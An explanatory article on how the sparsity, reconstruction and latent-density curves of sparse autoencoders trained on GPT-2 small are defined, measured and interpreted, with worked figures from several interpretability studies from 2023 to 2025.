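# Sparsity curves of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2-scale language models

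## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its sparsity and reconstruction are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, train SAEs on language models because the models' individual units are hard to interpret. One kind of curve used to describe a trained SAE plots how closely it reproduces the original state against the number of dictionary entries it uses. A second kind shows how often it uses each entry.

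Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers. Between layers, each token is represented by a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. An SAE works on the vector at one point in the network. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose layer 8, three quarters of the way through the network, reasoning that a late layer should hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. The closest comparison is Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI with the same number of layers and vector length.

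The reason to look for thousands of dictionary entries in a vector of 768 numbers is a hypothesis called superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. On the paper's account, the network represents each feature (a property of the input) as its own direction in activation space, and it uses more directions than the space has dimensions. At most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a 768-dimensional space, so the extra ones overlap and interfere. The interference is tolerable as long as each feature is rare, because features such as Korean text and HTTP requests then seldom occur on the same token. Rarity may also allow an observer to recover the features. Thousands of unknown coefficients cannot in general be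 determined from 768 numbers, but if only a few dozen are non-zero, the problem becomes one of compressed sensing, which is hard but sometimes soluble. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description, and the measurements below apply in either case.

### ReLU and TopK autoencoders

Write $x$ for the activation vector, $d = 768$ for its length and $n$ for the width of the SAE, the number of its latents. A latent is one hidden unit together with its dictionary direction. The standard ReLU SAE computes

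$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, so that the latents represent departures from a typical activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with $n$ encoder directions, one for each latent, and adds a bias. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so the bias acts as a threshold, and a latent is zero unless the activation points far enough in its encoder direction. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its dictionary direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), sums the results and adds the offset back.

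With an expansion factor of 32, the dictionary has 24,576 latents, and the two weight matrices together have about 38 million parameters, nearly a third as many as GPT-2 small.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty λ sets the weight on the L1 norm $\lVert z \rVert_1$, which is the sum of the latents' values. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they use the L1 norm instead. However, halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues force each dictionary direction to have length one.

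The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss is computed and how the activations are scaled. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the L1 term over the latents. In GPT-2 small, summing both terms would require a λ 768 times larger to keep the same balance. Doubling the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 term. Gao and colleagues rescale their inputs to length one and try values of λ from 0.0017 to 0.017. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.00008 for all its GPT-2 small SAEs. Comparing the sparsity of these SAEs requires counting active latents, because the λ values alone don't show which are sparser.

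Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with a TopK SAE, an adaptation of an older design called the k-sparse autoencoder. Its encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same, and the main loss is the squared error alone. There is no λ to tune, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents in advance. (Their code applies a ReLU too, to rule out negative values, but the $k$ largest are almost always positive anyway.) The price is rigidity. A comma and an obscure technical term each get exactly $k$ latents, whereas a ReLU SAE can spend more on one token than on another. Gao and colleagues themselves consider this probably suboptimal and would rather constrain the average.

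### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The L1 term silences some latents, but it also makes the active ones too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest case, an SAE with a single latent whose dictionary direction is already right and an activation of size 1. The latent's value $f$ then minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with λ = 1 the SAE outputs one half instead of 1. One latent is active at either value, so the shrinkage adds a squared error of 0.25 without reducing the number of active latents.

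For an activation of size $a$, the same calculation gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. So when latents do not overlap, the penalty sets the weakest ones to zero, as intended, but it also has the unwanted effect of reducing every active latent by $\lambda/2$.

To measure the effect in trained SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute a relative reconstruction bias,

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]},$$

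which equals 1 when rescaling the reconstructions by a common factor cannot improve them, and falls below 1 when they are too short. (In the one-latent example it is 0.25 / 0.5, or one half.) In a one-layer model they found γ below 1 for standard SAEs, and further below the larger λ was. If GPT-2 small behaves likewise, shrinkage hurts a ReLU SAE most at the sparse end of its curve.

To test whether shrinkage from the L1 penalty can be corrected after training, Gao and colleagues froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents on each token, then searched for the values that best reconstructed the activation. The new values tended to be higher in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward. The correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types. Rajamanoharan and colleagues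 similarly learned a rescaling and a shift for each latent of a frozen SAE, which recovered only a small part of the improvement from their own method. Both experiments suggest that the L1 penalty also leads training to worse directions, which rescaling the latents can't fix.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for L1 shrinkage during training. It replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. Before each dictionary update, it selects the active entries with an L1 penalty, then refits their values without the penalty so that the update never uses shrunken values.

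### Counting active latents

Suppose someone runs an SAE over $T$ tokens and makes a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a tick wherever a latent is active. The average number of ticks in a row is L0. The share of rows in which a given column has a tick is that latent's density. In symbols, with $z_{tj}$ for the value of latent $j$ on token $t$,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_{tj} > 0], \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[z_{tj} > 0].$$

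A lower L0 means a sparser code. Since adding up the ticks by rows or by columns gives the same total, the densities of all latents sum to L0:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j = L_0, \qquad \text{so the mean density is } \frac{L_0}{n}.$$

One of the GPT-2 small SAEs of Leask and colleagues has 24,576 latents and an L0 of about 43, meaning that about 43 latents fire on a typical token. Its mean density is therefore 43 / 24,576, or about 0.17%, so an average latent fires on fewer than two in a thousand tokens.

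The identity can be used to check published numbers. It also links the two kinds of curve, because L0 and width together determine the mean of the density distribution, but not its shape. Ten latents that each fired on 40% of tokens would account for 4 of the 43 latents active on an average token, leaving about 39 for the other 24,566. A few very common latents also pull the mean well above the typical density. If the base-10 logarithms of the densities followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median latent would be about half as dense as the mean.

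Sample size limits how precisely the density of a rare latent can be measured. In a sample of $T$ tokens, a latent fires a whole number of times, so the smallest observable non-zero density is $1/T$. If tokens are treated as independent draws, a latent with true density $p$ has a probability of about $e^{-pT}$ of never firing in the sample. That probability is 37% at $p = 1/T$ and falls to 5% only when the density reaches about $3/T$. Estimating the density to within about 10% takes about a hundred firings. Estimates from real text are less precise than this, because a topic that comes up once tends to come up again in the next sentence. Gao and colleagues drew their density histograms from 15 million tokens, so the smallest non-zero density they could observe was about $7 \times 10^{-8}$.

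The same difficulty affects the definition of a dead latent, one that never fires. No finite sample can establish "never", so each group picks a cut-off:

- Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has been silent for 10 million tokens.
- Choi and colleagues call it dead if its density is below one in a million.
- Bricken and colleagues, when looking for latents to restart during training, pick those silent for 12,500 training steps. At 8,192 activations a step that comes to about 102 million.

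A latent that fires on average once every two million tokens is expected to fire five times in 10 million tokens, so it would almost certainly count as alive under the 10-million-token rule, but it would count as dead under a threshold of one firing per million tokens. Dead latents still count towards the width $n$. If half of the 24,576 latents in the example were dead, L0 would still be 43, but the mean density of the live latents would be 0.35%.

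Some training methods use the cut-off for dead latents directly. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss to the TopK SAE, with a weight of 1/32, that trains dead latents (typically the 512 with the largest values) to account for the error left by the main reconstruction. A latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens therefore starts to receive training updates again. This makes $10^{-7}$ roughly the minimum density in their SAEs, although the loss has such a small weight that some latents may settle lower. A lower edge near $10^{-7}$ in a histogram of these densities partly reflects this rule, so it is weak evidence of how rare the rarest feature in GPT-2 small is.

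### Measuring reconstruction

The plainest measure is the raw mean squared error over tokens,

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

which some authors also divide by the 768 elements of the vector. It inherits the scale of the activations. The 24,576-latent SAE of Leask and colleagues has an MSE of 1.33, and without knowing how much the activations vary no reader can say whether that is good.

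Preprocessing also changes the measured error. Before passing each vector to the SAE, Gao and colleagues subtract the average of its elements and scale it to length one. This gives every token equal weight, so long vectors don't dominate the error. They believe a main effect is to reduce the importance of the first token in each context.

Normalised MSE removes the scale by dividing by the error of a trivial competitor, one that outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$ for every token:

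$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \text{normalised MSE}.$$

$R^2$ is the variance explained, which is also how Choi and colleagues define it. A normalised MSE of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means that the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation. Scores above 1 are possible. The formula averages the errors over all tokens before dividing, and averaging a separate ratio for each token would give a different number.

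Another option is to use an output of zero as the baseline and divide the reconstruction error by $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2^2$. This denominator equals $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert_2^2$, so it is never smaller than the mean baseline and can be much larger when the average activation is far from the origin. Most of an SAE's score can then come from learning one constant vector.

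All these measures treat every direction in activation space alike, while the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. A second family of measures therefore asks what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model on text, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers finish and records the cross-entropy, the model's average loss in predicting the next token. The change in cross-entropy is

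$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}} .$$

The subtraction is necessary because the unmodified model has a loss well above zero. Some researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the whole distribution over next tokens has changed.

Loss recovered turns the change into a fraction by comparing it with the damage done when the experimenter deletes (ablates) the activation:

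$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, arranges the terms differently but computes the same quantity. The value depends on what replaces the deleted activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and *SAEBench* replace it with zeros. The alternative is to replace it with the average activation, which gives later layers something closer to their usual input.

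This invented example compares the measures. Suppose the SAE's mean squared error is 10, the mean baseline's is 100 and the zero baseline's is 400. Suppose also that the language model's cross-entropy loss is 3.0 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) with its original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstructions, 8.4 with the average activation and 11.0 with zeros.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
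|---|---|---|
| Normalised MSE (mean baseline) | 10 / 100 | 0.10 |
| Same error against a zero baseline | 10 / 400 | 0.025 |
| Variance explained | 1 − 10 / 100 | 90% |
| Change in cross-entropy | 3.2 − 3.0 | 0.2 nats |
| Loss recovered (zero baseline) | 1 − 0.2 / 8.0 | 97.5% |
| Loss recovered (mean baseline) | 1 − 0.2 / 5.4 | 96.3% |

The losses are made up, but the last two percentages are those that Leask and colleagues report for their 24,576-latent SAE. The SAE adds the same amount of loss under either baseline, so dividing the 2.5% shortfall by the 3.7% shortfall shows that replacing activations with their average raised GPT-2 small's loss about two thirds as much as replacing them with zeros. This ratio depends on the model and layer but not on the SAE, so measuring against zeros instead of the mean raises the scores of poor SAEs most. Their narrowest SAE, with 768 latents, scores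 91.5% against zeros and 87.6% against the mean, a difference of 3.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the wider one.

Several of the groups that use loss recovered distrust it. Bricken and colleagues call their own percentage an overestimate, since a model with its only MLP layer (the block that holds its neurons) disabled may be an especially bad point of comparison. Gao and colleagues raise the same objection for the residual stream, where zeros wipe out nearly everything the earlier layers computed. This raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. In GPT-4, a much larger model, their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero baseline, yet left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This is a good reason to prefer the plain change in cross-entropy for GPT-2 small, or at least to ask for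 it alongside the percentage.

### How each curve is drawn

To draw a sparsity-reconstruction frontier, an experimenter trains several SAEs of the same width, each with a different value of λ or $k$, and plots one of the reconstruction measures against L0. The model, layer, preprocessing, training text, number of training tokens and evaluation text must be the same for every SAE, so that sparsity is the only important difference between them.

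The learning rate is an exception. A frontier should show the best reconstruction a method can reach at each L0, so it makes sense to try several learning rates and keep the best result, as Gao and colleagues did with four learning rates for their ReLU SAEs. A single badly trained SAE can make the frontier look worse around its L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw some frontiers on larger models get worse as more latents fired, and attributed this to training difficulties.

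L0, the horizontal axis of the sparsity curve, is chosen before training for a TopK SAE but results from training for a ReLU SAE, so two methods seldom land on the same value. To compare methods at exactly L0 = 128, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate linearly between neighbouring ReLU SAEs on logarithmic axes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs over a range of L0 from 20 to 200, with directly comparable baselines, because many evaluation scores change with sparsity. If only two SAEs are compared and their L0 differs, a better score could be due to either the method or the L0.

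A fair comparison can also hold training compute equal instead of width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this by giving the standard SAEs 50% more latents, because their own method took up to 1.5 times as much compute to train.

Each point on a true frontier needs its own training run. Training one TopK SAE and varying $k$ afterwards takes less compute, but it produces a different curve on the same axes. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving for values of $k$ slightly above the one used in training and then became substantially worse at higher values, as if the SAE had overfitted to the training value.

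A scaling curve instead plots error against width $n$ at fixed L0. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a power law, error $= \alpha n^{\beta}$, appears as a straight line with slope β. If increasing the width cannot remove some part of the error, the formula needs an added constant and the line flattens out. Holding λ fixed does not necessarily keep L0 fixed, because L0 can drift as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues plotted lines of constant λ with varying width, so both L0 and error may change along each line.

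Researchers must also choose how long to train each SAE. Gao and colleagues distinguish training every SAE until it converges from training each to the lowest error possible with a given amount of compute, and the two rules produce different scaling curves. A third option is to train SAEs of all widths on the same number of tokens, but this can leave the wide ones further from convergence than the narrow ones.

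Gao and colleagues point out that even a well-made scaling curve compares unlike things, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. With $k = 32$, going from 2,048 latents to 131,072 gives 64 times as many options for each active latent, or six more bits, so the choice of which latents fire can carry roughly 192 more bits per token. An infinitely wide SAE could have one latent for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as $k$ approaches 768. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

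A density curve needs only one SAE. The experimenter measures each latent's density $p_j$, the fraction of $T$ tokens on which it fires, and plots a histogram of $\log_{10} p_j$. Densities can span several powers of ten, so without the logarithm almost all latents would fall in the first bar. Latents that never fire have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so they must be given their own bar or left out, which lowers the total number of latents shown.

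The shapes of two such histograms are comparable only if the SAEs have the same $n$ and L0, because the mean density is L0 / $n$. Doubling the width at constant L0 moves the mean 0.3 units to the left on the logarithmic axis, regardless of what the latents have learned. The number of tokens must also match, because it determines the lowest density that can appear.

Comparisons of latent density must also account for the text and how it is split into contexts. Gao and colleagues use contexts of 64 tokens, and Leask and colleagues use contexts of up to 128. With the same SAE and the same GPT-2 small, a latent that fired only on the first token of each context would have a density of 1.6% in 64-token contexts and 0.8% in full 128-token contexts.

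## How often latents fire: density histograms from 2023 to 2025

Density histograms came into use because researchers had no better test of whether an SAE was working. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training runs and found none that reliably tracked how interpretable the latents were. They instead watched several signals, including the reconstruction error and the distribution of latent densities, which they call "an extremely useful guide". They expected a language model's features to vary widely in frequency, and the rare ones to be harder to learn because the training text contains fewer examples of them. On this view, a good histogram shows many live latents and stretches far to the left.

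### The ultra-low-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons, and trained SAEs on the activations of those neurons. The narrowest SAE had 512 latents, one per neuron, and the widest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Each saw about 8 billion activation vectors from the Pile, a large public collection of text. (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had just applied SAEs to models from the Pythia family, with an encoder that reused the decoder's weights. Bricken and colleagues took that work as a sign that the method would carry over to somewhat larger models.)

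Many of the resulting histograms have two peaks. Bricken and colleagues discuss an example with one peak near $10^{-5}$ and another near $10^{-7}$, where the first may itself be two peaks, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. They could interpret almost all the latents in the higher-density peak but almost none in the lower-density one, which they named the ultralow density cluster. Of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE, 168 (4%) never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one token in a million. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ fires about ten times in 100 million tokens, so a peak there is not just an effect of counting too few tokens.

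In small experiments the two peaks were often perfectly separate, but they tended to overlap when the dictionary was wide and the sparsity penalty was large. Bricken and colleagues could still tell the groups apart by also looking at each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and dictionary directions. They also found that wider dictionaries contained more interpretable latents, including rarer ones, and concluded that they had not yet found all the features of even a one-layer model.

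In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a clearly separate peak. He could not interpret them, and removing them only lowered the loss recovered from 92% to 91%.

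Nanda was surprised to find that almost all the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. He averaged their encoder directions and compared each latent with the average. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity was above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Thousands of latents therefore responded to nearly the same thing in the activations, and on one input, 95% of the rare latents fired at once. Their dictionary directions varied widely.

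An average such as L0 does not show this behaviour. Sixty per cent of the 16,384 latents is about 9,800, and if each fires on at most one token in 10,000, together they add less than 1 to L0. None of them is active on a typical token, but several thousand fire together on a few tokens.

The 60% in Nanda's SAE and the 7% in Bricken and colleagues' main one are based on cut-offs that differ by a factor of 100. Nanda compares the two figures and suggests that his simpler way of restarting rare latents may explain the gap. However, the right-hand peak in Bricken and colleagues' example, which is full of interpretable latents, lies near $10^{-5}$, below Nanda's threshold of $10^{-4}$. A latent that one study would have counted as healthy could therefore count as ultra-rare in the other. The rare peaks also differ. Most of Nanda's rare latents ended training with densities between $10^{-4.5}$ and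 $10^{-4}$, several hundred times higher than Bricken and colleagues' rare peak near $10^{-7}$.

### Are the rare latents still dying?

Bricken and colleagues thought the cluster was probably an artefact of SAE training and not a property of the transformer. Nanda leaned the other way at first, because a second SAE trained on the same model from a different random seed had nearly the same shared direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Chance in the starting weights can't explain that similarity, but a training process that always pushes useless latents in one direction could, since both SAEs were trained on the same model's activations with the same loss.

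A reader's comment under Nanda's post suggests such a process, in which the rare latents are dying but not yet dead. When a useless latent fires, the sparsity penalty changes its encoder so that it fires less. This happens only on tokens where the latent fires, so the encoder changes more slowly as the latent becomes rarer. Suppose that each firing lowers the logarithm of the density by a fixed amount. The density then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens seen, and the step from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ takes ten times as long as the step from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. A training run of ordinary length would end while the densities of many latents were still falling.

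The same account explains the shared direction. A latent that contributes nothing does best, as far as the loss is concerned, with encoder weights that fire as little as possible:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\big].$$

$w^*$ defines a plane with nearly all the activations on one side. (This compares only weights of similar length, since zero weights with a negative bias would silence the latent entirely.) The optimization problem is the same for every useless latent, so their weights all drift towards the same solution. Their dictionary directions receive a different training signal, which only limits the damage when the latent fires and does not push them towards each other. The firing pattern looks meaningless because it consists of the firings that training has not suppressed.

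Nanda had also tried to remove the cluster by training a new SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, but the new SAE formed another ultra-rare cluster around a new direction. This is what we would expect from the dying-latent account if there are several planes with almost all the activations on one side.

Some evidence from training also supports the account. Bricken and colleagues found that more of their ultra-rare latents died with longer training. According to the comment, their plots show that these latents have large negative biases, as expected if they are about to stop firing, and that the dot products of their encoder and dictionary directions are spread evenly around zero. For ordinary latents the dot product is close to 1, which makes sense for a latent that detects a direction and then writes the same direction back.

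Nanda's SAE fits this explanation less well. The dot products look similar, but the commenter found no unusually negative biases among its rare latents. Their densities also rose late in training, whereas dying latents should become steadily rarer. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda re-initialised all latents with densities below $10^{-5}$. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents began to drift upwards, until they crossed that threshold and were no longer reset. Nanda also reports a bug that let the length of the dictionary directions vary, and says it may have affected his other results.

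The dying-latent account is therefore convincing for the cluster near $10^{-7}$ but doubtful for Nanda's cluster, which may have a different cause. Nanda's cluster also seems to depend on the set-up. A follow-up in the comments used the same settings with a two-layer model and an SAE trained on the MLP's output instead of its neurons, and found some truly dead latents but few ultra-rare ones.

### Bloom's dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 small

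In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve ReLU SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, and he trained each on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, with a sparsity penalty of 0.00008.

Bloom considered the density histogram one of the most important things to get right. He wanted most latents to have densities from about $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ up to $10^{-3}$. A spike of latents that never fire means the sparsity penalty is too strong. Having many latents that fire on more than one token in 100 is also a bad sign. Such latents improve the reconstruction a great deal but are mostly hard to interpret, although a few are reasonable, such as one for tokens that begin with a space. Before 2024 he found it hard to avoid both faults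 at once, because a lower penalty leaves fewer latents dead but makes dense ones more likely.

The table gives Bloom's figures for seven of the twelve layers. The mean density of live latents is L0 divided by the number of live latents. GPT-2 small's own loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | Live latents | Mean density of live latents | Variance explained | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
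| 0 | 12.2 | 80.0% | 0.06% | 99.2% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 86.3% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 99.7% | 0.18% | 94.9% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 100% | 0.27% | 92.6% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 100% | 0.29% | 92.1% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 100% | 0.22% | 91.1% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 100% | 0.24% | 93.3% | 3.57 |

Bloom's summary gives an L0 of 5 in the first layer, but his detailed figures give 12.24. The loss stays below 3.6 at every layer, though the dictionaries fail on long texts.

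The mean of the histogram moves to the right with depth. Between layer 0 and layer 9, the mean density of live latents grows by a factor of 4.6, or two thirds of an order of magnitude, and the spike of dead latents disappears. After layer 9, the mean falls slightly.

Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that using the same L1 penalty at every layer could make L0 rise with depth, even if later layers don't have more features active on each token. Activations grow longer with depth, and the squared error grows faster with their length than the L1 term does, so doubling their length is equivalent to halving the penalty. The effectively weaker penalty in later layers raises L0 and also tends to keep latents alive. The rise in L0 therefore can't show how many features a layer has. The variance explained is more informative, because it gets worse up to layer 10, even though the later SAEs use several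 times as many latents as the first and a weaker penalty should have improved it. This suggests that the later activations are harder to rebuild from a few dictionary entries.

If all 24,576 latents at layer 9 had a density of one in a thousand or less, at most 24.6 would be active per token on average. The actual L0 is 71.1, so latents with densities above one in a thousand must account for at least 46 of the active latents. If most latents in the histogram fall in the range Bloom prefers, a minority above that range does most of the firing.

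### Ghost gradients

A dead latent is hard to revive because its input to the ReLU is negative. Its output is zero and stays zero under small changes to the encoder, so the latent gets no gradient to train on. Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at four points in training, giving each one a new direction copied from an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. Reconstruction suddenly gets worse after each resampling, and Bloom found that waiting for it to recover made training much longer.

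Ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic that Bloom learned of in January 2024, supply the missing training signal directly. The method works on the part of the activation that the SAE has failed to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat{x}$. For each dead latent it replaces the ReLU with an exponential,

$$g_j = \exp\big(w_j \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_j\big),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the latent's encoder direction and bias. The exponential is always positive and always has a slope. An extra loss term then trains the dead latents to fit $e$ with these substitute values, which moves them towards something the rest of the dictionary has missed. The substitute values appear only in this extra term, and the ordinary reconstruction still uses the ReLU. Bloom applied the term to any latent that had been silent for 5,000 training steps, and compared its effect to buoyancy.

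However, Bloom's code mistakenly computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(\cdot))$ instead of $\exp(\cdot)$, a bug that a reader noticed within a day of the release. For a dead latent, the ReLU returns zero, so the exponential is always 1 and its gradient with respect to the encoder is again zero. Training could still update the dead latent's dictionary direction, but not its encoder, which determines when the latent fires.

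Bloom then ran ablation experiments and withdrew part of his explanation. He had halved the number of latents from about 50,000 when he introduced ghost gradients, and the smaller dictionary alone reduced the number of dead latents. A corrected version of ghost gradients reduced the number further. The 100% live latents in the later layers are therefore not evidence for the method. The weaker effective penalty at those layers probably also helped keep latents alive.

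### A single peak in OpenAI's autoencoders

Later in 2024, Gao and colleagues published density histograms for TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The logarithm of the density roughly follows a normal distribution, without a second cluster like the one Bricken and colleagues had described.

Gao and colleagues also plot each latent's importance, which they define as $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$, its average squared value over all tokens. Each dictionary direction has length one, so removing latent $j$ shifts the reconstruction by a distance $z_j$. If that shift is perpendicular to the existing error, the squared error grows by $z_j^2$, so importance estimates how much the latent contributes to reconstruction. A latent can be important because it fires often or because it fires strongly. The logarithm of importance looks closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than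 a normal distribution, so more latents have an importance far above or below the typical value.

When Gao and colleagues increase the width at a fixed $k$, both peaks move to lower values. For density, this is mostly because the mean is fixed at $k/n$, which at $k = 32$ is 1.6% for 2,048 latents and 0.024% for 131,072, so we can learn little about GPT-2 small's features from the shift. It is more informative that there is still a single peak at different widths, because a second cluster of almost silent latents could have formed as the dictionary grew, with the mean still at $k/n$.

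The sample of 15 million tokens is small for finding a cluster near $10^{-7}$, but a large cluster would still have shown up at the left edge of the histogram as many latents with one, two or three firings. A latent of that density is expected to fire 1.5 times in the sample and has about a 78% chance of firing at least once.

Two features of the TopK training method could explain why no such cluster formed. First, it has no L1 penalty to push useless latents towards silence, the proposed cause in the dying-latent account. Second, its auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues describe as similar to ghost gradients, helps revive latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. When Gao and colleagues used no countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents were dead in an SAE for GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from the auxiliary loss and from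 starting each encoder direction parallel to its dictionary direction. But the model, the place in the network and the training method all differ from those of Bricken and colleagues, so the comparison can't show which difference removed the second peak.

### The same few dense latents

At the right-hand end of the histogram are latents that fire on a large share of all tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest ones by hand in a variety of GPT-2 small SAEs at layer 8, trained in different ways and with different widths, and kept finding the same latents:

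- The densest fires on about 40% of tokens, and more strongly the later a token comes in its context.
- The next fires on about 35% and does the reverse, growing stronger towards the start of the context but leaving out the first token.
- The third fires on about 30%. It takes its largest values on the first token, mostly in a narrow band between 14.6 and 14.8.
- Another recurring latent fires on about 20%. Its strongest activations come from repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers and records of chess games.

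The pattern of the two position latents suggests that they would fire on more tokens, with lower activation values, but Gao and colleagues think the TopK rule probably prevents this.

Labels based on the strongest activations describe only a small part of what the first-token and repetition latents do. In 64-token contexts, 1.6% of tokens come first, and about 95% of the first-token latent's activations occur at other positions. Those activations are much weaker, and Gao and colleagues could not interpret them. They conjecture that the weak values are interference from the first-token direction. A random sample of the repetition latent's activations also looks mostly unrelated to repetition.

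Gao and colleagues also often found pairs among the ten densest latents whose dictionary directions are almost exactly opposite. The first-token latent and the repetition latent both seem always to have such a partner, and the less dense member of the pair always appears uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect a failure of optimisation in which the denser latent fires on tokens where it should not and the other fires to cancel it. In a TopK SAE, this would waste two of the $k$ places on each such token.

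Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, read the same pairs differently. A latent can't take negative values, so a single latent can only represent one half of a line. Suppose a model stores a quantity $u$ along one direction, and $u$ can be positive or negative. The SAE then needs two latents, one for each sign:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u).$$

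On this view the pair is the correct way for an SAE to represent a signed quantity that is present on most tokens.

To measure how common opposed pairs are, Sun and colleagues compare each latent with every other one. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two dictionary directions, and take the highest product as the latent's score. A score near 1 means the two latents are either opposed or identical, but they found no identical ones. Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens score above 0.9. This part of the study includes a TopK SAE they trained at layer 11 of GPT-2 small, and its densest latents also form opposed pairs.

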